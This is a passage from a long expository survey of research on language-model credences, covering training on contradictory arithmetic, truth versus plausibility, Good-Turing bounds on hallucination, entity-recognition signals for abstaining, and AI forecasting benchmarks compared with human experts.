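| In training | 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
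| In training | 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| In training | 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Held out | 86 million | 45.5% | 52.4% |
| Held out | 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| Held out | 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The figures for small models are low because these models spread probability over answers that never occurred, not because they favour errors. One with 3.5 million parameters gave about a third of its probability to errors even after training only on correct answers. The figures for the false rule fall slightly below 50% in training because its answers are a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable.

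On held-out problems, models show a clear preference only from 418 million parameters, the size at which Krestnikov also switched to a newer design. A model of the older design with 413 million parameters scored 51.2%, too close to 50% to count as a clear preference. The preference stays at about 5 to 7 percentage points in larger models. This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposals that training on contradictory text can favour unseen truths, but the effect is small and comes from artificial mathematics.

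Krestnikov first explained the effect by compression. A model can store one correct rule compactly but has to memorize random errors one by one, so it should favour the system that takes less space to store. If so, making the false system more complicated should strengthen the preference for the correct one. When one experiment increased the number of competing false rules from one to ten, the correct answer went from winning 47% of pairwise comparisons to winning 90%, but only because the extra rules divided the errors' probability among more alternatives. The correct answer's own share of the probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. A second experiment gave a single false rule more constants to store, and again the apparent gain disappeared once the researcher counted every possible error. Compression remains the motivation for the work, but Krestnikov no longer claims to have measured it.

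It does seem to matter whether a model can predict the error. In a further test on held-out problems, the last digit of one number determined the error by a rule that a model could learn. The correct answer's share fell to 43.4% in a model with 474 million parameters, compared with 54.9% when the errors were unpredictable. The model still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the particular error the digit determined, so it may simply have become less sure of its arithmetic. In one unexplained exception, a simple false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem lost to the correct answer at every model size tested. The correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters.

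The main difficulty for this proposal is that many real falsehoods are systematic. Astrology has rules, and the geologists who rejected continental drift had a theory. When Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models showed no preference for the originals. Frequency also matters, since models preferred the false rule's answer in 72% of cases when that rule supplied 60% of the solutions instead of half.

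A defender could reply that these false systems are unusually isolated from facts that would contradict them. The rule *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c* makes 2 × (3 + 4) equal to 10, but anyone who adds first gets 14. False theories in real text constantly conflict with other facts in this way, and a model might learn to avoid the conflicts. Krestnikov added chained checks to the problems, which raised the correct answer's success in pairwise comparisons. But there is no measurement of the share of probability the model gives that answer, so the improvement may be another artefact of the pairwise test.

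### Truth and what sounds true

Any of these processes might teach a model to recognize what sounds true rather than what is true. The two nearly coincide in ordinary text, so to tell which one the model has learned, an experimenter has to look for false statements that sound true or true statements that sound false.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models pick up "is true" or "sounds true" from examples that fit both. They used copies of two open models, Olmo 3 and Apertus, saved at different points in training. They first showed a model obvious examples labelled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. Then they asked it about surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. The two patterns give different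 answers for these claims, so the model's answers show which one it has picked up.

Models switched back and forth between the two during training, as they did on other tests that pit a shallow pattern against a deeper one. In one test, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the next sum broke the sequence. The larger Olmo 3 model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. Averaging five saved copies reduced the swings but did not remove them. Larger models favoured the deeper pattern more often, but on harder tasks they switched too.

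Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and deep ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they made the model's behaviour on the sums more stable by choosing that text, but they did not try this with the truth test.

The model probably retained the facts about Mercury and frogs throughout and changed how it interpreted the task, since it seems unlikely to have repeatedly forgotten and relearned them. If so, a model can have a truth direction in its activations without using it. How much a model favours the truth may also depend partly on when its developers happened to stop training.

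Relying on plausibility can be reasonable. If 85% of the claims that sound right are true, a model that gives each of them 0.85 is calibrated, although it will be badly wrong about the misconceptions among them. TruthfulQA and the test of surprising truths are deliberately made up of cases where plausibility misleads, so a model can do poorly on them and still have useful credences in general. A credence in a supported claim should measure how plausible the claim is on the evidence, but a model might instead judge plausibility by fluent wording or familiar names.

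### Which claims each proposal could reach

The four proposals differ in how far they extend beyond what the corpus states.

| Proposal | Reworded claims | Entailed claims | Supported claims | Arbitrary facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled answers | Yes | Only by correcting the premises | Yes, if people have answered similar questions | No |
| Truthful authors | Yes | Only if the model can derive the answer | Yes, if reliable authors judge similar cases well | No |
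| True company | Yes | Only if the model can derive the answer | When the claim comes with others the model can check | Only by trusting a document in the prompt |
| A shared rule | Yes | Yes, if the model has learned the rule | Possibly, but untested | No |

Pooling works best on questions that people have already answered. No document says whether Lawton was older than Foch, but many may give each birth year, and the model still has to combine the two. When Abreu and colleagues asked about conclusions that needed facts from two different simulated authors, a model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. For the unseen claim that Millford lies on a river, a model could pool what people have written about other towns with names ending in "-ford", but the answer would depend on which towns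 it treats as similar, which is a matter of inductive bias.

Imitating a truthful type of author mostly helps a model choose between answers it can already produce. In the experiment with equations, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever author it was imitating. Joshi and colleagues accept that, if their hypothesis is right, a model could not extend truthfulness to a context where it had seen no true statements. Imitating a careful geologist might still improve a model's credence in a new claim about rocks, if the model has also learned how such geologists weigh evidence.

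The mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues describe compares the text with a remembered answer, so it cannot check an unseen claim directly. It can only extend confidence from neighbouring claims. If a document in the prompt states ten checkable facts correctly and then gives a stranger's birthday, the correct facts are good evidence that the date is right too. When the prompt only asks for the birthday, the model has no neighbouring claims to use as evidence.

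A shared rule helps most with entailed claims, because a model that has learned to add can apply the rule to sums nobody has written. For supported claims, the same mechanism would have to work with patterns that have exceptions, like the one about "-ford" names, but Krestnikov tested only problems with definite answers. No rule connects a stranger to a date of birth, so even a corpus with no false statements would not help a model work out the date.

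## Facts on which the corpus is silent

A model cannot infer a person's birthday if its corpus contains neither the date nor any pattern that would help predict it. But researchers can estimate how often a model will encounter facts missing from its corpus by counting the facts that appear there only once.

### Good–Turing estimation

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 mentions of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears many times, but 1,500 people's birthdays appear exactly once. Facts like these 1,500 are called singletons, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of mentions, here 15%. Good–Turing estimation uses this rate to estimate the probability that the next mention will be of a person's birthday that the corpus doesn't contain.

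This works because a mention picked at random from the 10,000 can be treated as the next to arrive. In 15% of cases it is a singleton, so the other 9,999 mentions do not include that birthday. Suppose a fact makes up a share *p* of all mentions in the long run. The chance that it is absent from *n* − 1 mentions and then appears in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Its chance of appearing exactly once in *n* mentions is *n* times as large. Summing this second chance over all facts gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by *n* gives the expected singleton rate, which therefore equals the probability that the *n*th mention is new. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, however common or rare the individual facts are.

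We can't tell from the estimate which birthdays are missing, or how many. The 15% of future mentions could be spread over a few thousand people or a few million. The 15% is also a share of mentions, not people. If the other 8,500 mentions concern only 500 celebrities, three quarters of the people in the corpus are singletons, but the singleton rate is still 15%.

### From missing facts to false statements

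Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to prove a minimum rate at which some base models must hallucinate, meaning that they write plausible falsehoods. One of their examples is a sentence about what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. They made the conditions deliberately favourable to the model:

- The training documents are independent draws from a source that never changes.
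- Each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary claim that could be true or false, and the source contains only true ones.
- False factoids outnumber true ones by at least *e*ˢ to 1.
- Given the training documents, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in the source.
- The model writes without a prompt.

They also use "calibrated" in a special sense. If we collect all the factoids that a model writes with a given probability, their average probability in the source should be the same. This compares the model with the text it learned from, whereas ordinary calibration compares stated probabilities with how often claims are true. Miscalibration, *M*, runs from 0 to 1. If *S* is the singleton rate and *n* the number of training documents, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

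share of false output ≥ *S* − *M* − 3*e*⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*).

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 10,000 documents with the 15% singleton rate, and there are a million false factoids for every true one. For δ = 0.01, the third term is 0.0003 and the last is 0.062, so with 99% probability at least 8.8% of the model's output is false. With 100 million documents and the same singleton rate, the minimum is 14.9%.

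The proof starts from the fact that about 15% of what the source will produce next is new, so a model that matches the source has to give unseen factoids about 15% of its probability. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Even a model that remembered all 1,500 singletons perfectly would write falsehoods in place of the facts it had never seen.

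No proof could raise the minimum much above the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorizes its corpus, then divides 85% of its probability equally among the facts it has seen and the other 15% equally among all unseen factoids. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 15% of its output is false.

A model could escape this result by being badly calibrated, but that alone would not make its new statements true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the calibration requirement and look only at how much probability a model gives to statements outside its corpus. Call this *g*. If at most *K* statements are true and *U* are unseen, then with probability at least 1 − δ the model's rate of false output is at least

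*g* × (1 − *K*/(δ*U*)).

If *K* is a millionth of *U*, practically everything new the model generates is false. In this framework, a model can avoid falsehoods entirely only by repeating the corpus. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on which outputs are true could let a real model generate new statements with fewer errors.

In Kalai and Vempala's framework, any statement that Wikipedia does not contain counts as false for a model trained on Wikipedia, and the model hallucinates whenever it produces one. If Wikipedia never compares Lawton's and Foch's ages, the true claim that Lawton was older would be a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by excluding from the factoids what they call systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523. They see no statistical reason for a model to get those wrong, so their theorem applies to arbitrary facts and not to entailed claims.

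### Questions and abstentions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. The classifier is tested on an equal mix of true statements from the source and random errors. They prove that the model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's, less some corrections that are usually small. The classifier does no better than a coin toss on birthdays missing from the corpus, so nearly every birthday the model produces for those people will be wrong.

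Their theorem on arbitrary facts assumes that questions come from a fixed distribution and that each has one correct answer, with only one way to write it. Chance picks that answer from a list, with every option equally likely and no connection to the answers to other questions. Each training example either gives the correct answer or abstains. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *S* − 2/*K* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − γ.

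Here *N* is the number of training examples, *S* is the share of them that are singletons (ignoring abstentions), and *K* is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, γ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives answers that it assigns a probability above 1/*K* and how often the source gives those same answers.

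For the corpus of 10,000 birthday mentions, the third term is 0.90, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the error rate. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 15%, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 13.0% of the time. A companion result gives a calibrated method that is wrong at most 15.1% of the time.

The new theorem works much better for birthdays than the old one. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, the old formula would subtract 0.82 at 99% confidence, while the new one subtracts 2/364, or about 0.005. But the 2/*K* term makes the new formula useless for yes-or-no questions, where *K* is 1 and it subtracts 2. For questions with four options, it subtracts two thirds.

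A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. This does not contradict the theorem, because such a model is badly calibrated (γ is 1 if the source always answers). Next-token training discourages this mismatch, because if a model gives its more probable answers too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up lowers the loss. A base model therefore learns to abstain about as often as its training text does, which is not very often for text from the Web.

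### Correct credences in unknown facts

These theorems limit what a model writes, but they don't prevent it from having the right credences. Suppose a model has no information about a stranger and gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365. If a program draws one of those dates as the answer, it will be wrong 99.7% of the time. The error comes from presenting one date as the answer. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, because about one stranger in 365 was born on each date (ignoring leap years and seasonal differences).

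Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in early 2025, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. Each answer on its own is misleading, but the disagreement between them suggests that the model had little confidence in any of the dates. A model could state its low confidence directly, though Kalai and colleagues point out that claiming to be "1/365 certain" of a date would sound unnatural.

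A base rate can also justify a high credence in an unseen truth. With no information about a stranger, a model can assign 0.997 to the claim that the stranger was not born on 3 May, and 0.59 to the claim that the stranger was born in a month with 31 days. Both claims are true of most strangers, but base rates can't be used to identify the strangers for whom they are false.

The model has to learn these base rates from text, where the frequencies may differ from those in the world. People sometimes enter 1 January in a form when they don't know the real birthday, so a model that matched the frequencies in its corpus might give that date too much credence. For other facts, it isn't clear what the alternatives are. The possible birthdays are the days of the year, but there is no similar list of colours for a kiosk in Madrid. A reasonable credence that the kiosk is green depends on how common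 green kiosks are there and on whether turquoise counts as green.

### Objections to the theorems

Few real facts are completely arbitrary. A person who ate the same lunch every day last month probably ate it last Tuesday too. Kalai and Vempala partly allow for this with a version of their theorem in which some unseen factoids may be up to *r* times as likely as the average one, which multiplies the third term of their formula by *r*. In the example with a million falsehoods for every truth, the term grows only from 0.0003 to 0.003 if *r* is 10. If *r* is 1,000, it grows to 0.3, and the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. They accept that a model may hallucinate less about people with predictable habits, because it can learn the habits. The objection is therefore correct about supported claims, but mild patterns do not prevent errors when there are enough false alternatives.

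The assumptions about the training data are also unrealistic. If fifty newspapers reprint one obituary, the birthday in it is no longer a singleton, although only one person reported it, and the estimate of what is missing comes out too low. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, which raises the estimate. Real text also contains errors, and Kalai and colleagues reply that these should only make a model less accurate. That is a good answer for errors but not for every simplification. Real documents contain several facts each, and Kalai and Vempala concede that real models might therefore do better than the theorem suggests. The theorems are thus better for explaining why a model hallucinates than for predicting how often it will.

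Singletons cannot explain all hallucinations either. Authors, publishers and libraries all list published works, so most references should appear in a large corpus several times. Yet models became notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which restates the theorem on arbitrary facts, suggests that the models may have stored the real references badly even though the corpus contained them.

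Experiments support the general relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained bigram models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They counted a generated record as a hallucination if it combined real names wrongly, such as by naming Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the singleton rate partly because miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts, also rose.

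Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some training examples, in some cases as few as 5%. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight settings they tested. The repetition adds no information about unseen facts. It makes the model write familiar facts more often than their share of the text warrants, which leaves less probability for new combinations.

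A more direct objection is that assistants can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues agree, and say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point, but notes that accuracy can never reach 100% because some questions are impossible to answer. Assistants still guess, partly because many tests reward guessing. But the theorems don't rule out training a model to abstain, provided it can detect when it has no basis for an answer.

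### Detecting a gap

One useful signal is whether the model recognizes the name in the question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Some directions indicated whether the model recognized an entity as one it could recall facts about. Altering activations along these directions could make an assistant refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused.

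The researchers found the directions in the base model, so next-token training had already produced the signal, and assistant training apparently repurposed it. This makes sense, since a model can predict text better if it can detect whether it has facts to draw on. Their early evidence suggests that the directions work by interfering with the parts of the network that normally carry an entity's attributes to the final token, where the answer forms.

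In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small assistant model. Features that lead it to decline were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model declined to say which sport an invented person called Michael Batkin played, but it made up an answer when the researchers activated the features for familiar names. The mechanism also failed without interference when the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he did not write. His name probably activated the familiar-name features enough to stop the model from declining, although it could not recall any of his papers.

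A model therefore can't decide whether to answer just by recognizing a name. Einstein's name is familiar, but no model has information about what he had for lunch on 3 May 1921. To abstain at the right times, a model needs to detect whether it has the particular fact or could work it out. Kalai and Vempala compare inventing a book title with writing 17 < 124,398. Even if nobody has written either one down, people know they can safely produce the inequality but not the title. Kalai and Vempala conjecture that models may be able to represent this difference too.

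Assistants vary widely even at recognizing unknown names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to sort 200 invented species of microbe by how much they knew about each, and allowed them to answer "NA". About a third of the time, the models chose a level of knowledge instead. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5 nano and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 nano is the smallest model in its family and did slightly better than the full GPT-5, so recognizing unknown names does not require the largest models.

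### The "unknowable" questions of ConfidenceBench

The 50 unknowable questions by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, such as the one about the kiosk in Madrid, test whether models recognize a gap when the question contains no invented names. In one sense the strong models did, since they generally stated a confidence of 25%, as a random guesser should. But they chose the correct option more often than that, so their stated confidence was too low.

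The stated 25% is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. The prompt defined 25 as "guessing randomly among the 4 options", so a model could produce that number just by classifying a question as seemingly unanswerable and repeating the prompt. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the stated probabilities may partly reflect the prompt. A model's choice of option could still depend on associations that did not affect its stated confidence. The choices would then contain information about the truth that the stated confidence lacked.

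That information could come from regularities in the world. Some colours are more common than others for street kiosks, and a model may have read enough about Madrid to favour the likelier ones. It could also come from the person who wrote all the questions and their wrong options. People are bad at inventing alternatives exactly as plausible as the truth, and they may put the right answer in some positions more often than others. Regularities in the world would also help a model with other unseen claims about cities, while patterns in one person's question-writing would help it only with tests by that person. A simple way to look for those patterns would be to show models the options without the questions.

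The single human tester got 14 of these 50 questions right (28%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 42%. This is weak evidence that people cannot see whatever pattern the models use. The tester had internet access but only a minute per question, and someone else might have done better or worse. Fifty questions are also few for judging a model, since guessing would produce 19 or more correct answers (38%) about 3% of the time. The researchers ran each model three times, but repeating the same questions does not enlarge the sample of unknowable facts.

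The scoring also hides what the models achieved, because it applies the Brier score only to the option a model chooses. A random guesser who states 25% scores 0.1875. A model that finds a real pattern, chooses correctly 40% of the time and states 40% scores 0.24, which is worse, because outcomes are harder to predict when the chance of being right is closer to one half. If the test instead added up the squared errors over all four options, and the model gave 0.4 to its choice and 0.2 to each of the others, it would correctly rank above the guesser, with a score of 0.72 against 0.75.

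A lottery would test arbitrary facts more cleanly. An experimenter could roll a die to decide which of four coloured cards to put in a drawer, then ask a model which card is there. Nothing about the world or the wording of the question would hint at the right card, so the correct credence in each card would be 25%. If the model chose correctly much more often than that over several hundred such questions, the answers would probably have leaked.

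## Tests on discoveries and events later than the training data

Elections, prices and experiments test a model's judgment better than a lottery does, because people write a great deal about their causes beforehand. Events after the model's training cutoff provide the cleanest sample of claims that the training data supports, because no training document can report their outcomes.

Researchers have got very different results from these tests. By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as expert humans on questions about politics, economics and other current affairs. In another test that year, leading models did no better than chance at predicting whether scientific advances would occur. The results depend partly on the subject and partly on how experimenters choose and word their questions.

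### How outcomes leak

Scientific results often become public, for example as preprints, long before their official publication date. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the earliest date found for each paper across several databases, including preprint servers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used papers published after 31 March 2025 and switched off web search. That date is too early for at least one of the models tested, GPT-5.2, whose cutoff OpenAI gives as August 2025. Results that leak into the training data mostly raise scores, so leaks cast more doubt on high scores than on low ones.

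The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. An acronym that the discoverers coined shows that there was a discovery, so Wu and colleagues removed new names. Specific details can also give a discovery away. One of their questions is whether, by December 2025, a method will show that drugs favouring the release of a molecule called GTP over its binding enhance the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice, without increasing the effects on breathing and the heart. Hardly anyone would think to ask that unless somebody had already shown it. A model could exploit this by always answering "yes", so Wu and colleagues added altered claims to which the answer is supposed to be "no".

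The surest way to prevent a model from having seen the answer is to collect its forecast before the outcome exists. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in ForecastBench, an ongoing competition. But the answers take time to arrive, so the early results come mostly from questions with short deadlines.

### Predicting the results of experiments

In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, a set of neuroscience abstracts, each paired with a copy whose findings had been plausibly altered. They took the version a model gave the higher probability as its choice. The models chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The models were also right more often when they strongly favoured one version.

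The same group later trained a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on neuroscience papers, and it roughly matched the experts. Models trained on papers with the characters in reverse order did about as well as models trained on normal text. Statistical patterns in the literature may therefore be enough to pick out the real abstract, without much understanding. Some of those patterns are evidence about which results are likely, but others may only be signs that somebody has edited an abstract.

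Also in 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and at 0.90 for studies that were unpublished and so could not have been in the training data. This is a favourable case for a language model, because ordinary text contains a lot of evidence about how people react to messages.

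Results of experiments in the natural sciences have proved harder to predict. Sehwag and colleagues had specialists turn 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology into questions. Each question told the model how the experiment was set up and what was measured, and the model had to predict the result by choosing an option, writing a description or giving a number within an acceptable range. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right. A separate group of specialists, three quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields and got about 20% right.

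The weakest models may hardly have beaten guessing. Two fifths of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options. If each had one correct option, guessing on those and getting everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%. (Some had several correct options, which makes guessing harder.)

A forecaster can have low accuracy and still assign good credences. Scientists often run an experiment because they can't predict the result, and a good forecaster would give any one prediction about it a low credence. Sehwag and colleagues therefore asked experts and models to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. Experts were correct on about 5% of the questions they rated 1 and about 80% of those they rated 5. Models were correct on about 20% of questions at every rating.

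The experts' ability to sort the questions lowers their Brier score considerably. Suppose the questions fall into two groups, and experts are right about 5% of the first and 80% of the second. For their overall accuracy to be 20%, a fifth of the questions must be in the second group. An expert who gives answers a credence of 0.05 in the first group and 0.8 in the second has a Brier score of 0.07, while an equally accurate expert who gives every answer 0.2 scores 0.16.

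The models got more answers right on questions that the experts rated as predictable, but the models' own ratings failed to pick out those questions. This is a clearer failure than the models' low accuracy, since the experts were no more accurate.

Models also had trouble selecting relevant facts. Background information chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Every model answered correctly about more than 70% of this information when asked directly, yet most did better when the prompt repeated the facts they had gotten right. Background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered their accuracy. The leading models in this test included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

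### Whether an advance will happen

Wu and colleagues built a larger test, called CUSP, from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. Most are papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* or widely read papers on AI. The model predicts whether an advance will occur by a certain date, which of four approaches will produce it, and when the result will appear. It also proposes its own solution to the problem. GPT-5.4, since superseded, picked the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49.1% on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%.

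If models understand how science works but can't foresee what will happen, they should do much better on events from before their cutoffs, which their training data may cover. The table compares results from before and after the cutoffs for the four models with events in both periods.

| Model | Yes or no, before cutoff | Yes or no, after | Approach, before cutoff | Approach, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
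| GPT-5.4 | 50.3% | 49.1% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5% | 52.6% | 76.2% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.8% | 48.0% | 61.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.6% | 52.6% | 49.7% | 46.6% |

Accuracy in choosing the approach falls by 3 to 6 points after the cutoff, so novelty seems to make this task harder. But the yes-or-no scores are near chance both before and after the cutoff, so novelty can't be the main reason they are low.

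Web search did not solve the problem, as it should have if the models had simply failed to memorize the earlier papers. On a sample of 500 events, unrestricted search raised GPT-5.4's yes-or-no score only from 49.9% to 59.9%. For events before its cutoff, search improved its Brier score on true claims from 0.238 to 0.025, which is nearly perfect, but worsened its score on altered claims from 0.350 to 0.487. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25. GPT-5.4 had evidently found the papers but also accepted many of the altered claims.

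Some of these answers were plain mistakes. One question was whether any system would reach 90% on a programming benchmark by June 2025. GPT-5.4 found scores of about 85% and answered "yes" because progress was rapid. Other cases are less clear. One paper reported that in certain catalysts, interactions between metals matter more than the effects of the oxide that supports them. The altered claim adds "for particle sizes below 2 nm", and the expected answer is "no". But the abstract applies its theory to nanoparticles and even to atoms, and doesn't say that the finding fails below 2 nm. Wu and colleagues required only that the abstract no longer directly support an altered claim, so the claim could still be true.

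The claim about GTP was true, but GPT-5.4 answered "no" on the grounds that such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. This reasoning is sensible for narrow claims in general, since most never come true, but it fails on CUSP because the true claims there come from papers that did appear.

Question design doesn't fully explain the low scores. On yes-or-no questions about 100 events in AI research, people got 73.0% right, while GPT-4o got 52.5% right with the same evidence. The participants may have half-remembered some of the events, although the researchers told them to skip any they recognized. GPT-4o, an old model, reached 77.9% on the larger sample when it could search freely. So a careful reader of the source can reject many of the altered claims.

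Wu and colleagues also report that the models did worse than a program that always answers "no", which would be right 57.03% of the time. This comparison is misleading because 57.03% is the share of all yes-or-no questions whose answer is "no", while the models' scores average their accuracy on true claims and their accuracy on altered claims. Always answering "no" would score 50% by that measure.

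Models tended to predict that advances would come later than they did, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. Selection could also produce this pattern, because every advance in the main test had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who correctly expects similar advances to arrive at various times up to 2030 will look too pessimistic about the ones that have already arrived. Asking about an advance that hasn't happened yet avoids this problem. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use a computer, was 79.6%, Wu and colleagues asked models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the tested models had predicted. This is only one case, but it supports their conclusion that models underestimate the pace of progress.

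### Weighing evidence about a hypothesis

Igoe, Grand and colleagues tested credences more directly in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026). Each question states a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The model is given the results of up to 16 related experiments and answers with the probability that the hypothesis is true. The questions come from public data on drugs, gene editing and inherited traits, so some of the answers may have been in the training data. Half of the hypotheses are true, and a model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

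Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both since superseded, assigned the true one a higher probability about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively. Yet their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, because the probabilities they stated were generally too low.

Suppose, for example, that half of a set of hypotheses each have a 70% chance of being true and the other half each have a 30% chance. A model that assigns 0.5 to the first half and 0.1 to the second ranks them perfectly, but its expected Brier score is 0.25. Adding 0.2 to every answer would improve the score to 0.21.

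The models' low credences may be more reasonable than they look. Most drugs have little effect on most genes, so a low credence would be reasonable for a randomly chosen hypothesis about a drug's effect on a gene. But Igoe and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of true and false hypotheses. When they told the models to start from a credence of 0.5, calibration improved modestly, but the models got worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

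Training on outcomes helped much more. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, on 96,000 such questions. The training penalized inaccurate probabilities by the Brier score or a similar rule, so the best strategy was to state the true probability. The most accurate version, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text, had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. The trained model did no better when it reasoned in writing.

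It is less clear whether the model learned to weigh evidence in general. Igoe and colleagues trained additional versions on two of the three kinds of data and tested them on the third. These versions kept 26% to 70% of the performance of the version trained on all three. Their calibration carried over, but their ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones did not. The calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses were true in each domain.

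Within the domains it had practised on, Qwen3 learned to respond to evidence more sensibly. Before training, its immediate answers changed about eight times as much as the evidence justified, measured in log odds. One trained version changed its answers by close to the right amount. The version with the best Brier score still changed them more than twice as much as it should have, so accurate credences don't guarantee that a model will revise them correctly.

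### AI systems and expert forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. According to the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark has two types of question. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates "dataset" questions from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. Forecasters answer different sets of questions, so the organizers adjust their Brier scores for question difficulty.

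The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the leading model in October 2025, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which scored 0.117, with a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later, which scored 0.102. Extending the trend, the institute predicted that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

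Parity with superforecasters probably came sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters still ranked first overall that month, with a Brier Index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better, and 69.3 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.094. Lightning Rod sells forecasting models, and its own Foresight-v3 came fourth with 67.7, or about 0.104.

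The change was most striking on market questions, which often concern one-off events. In April, superforecasters scored about 0.039 on them and the best AI system 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

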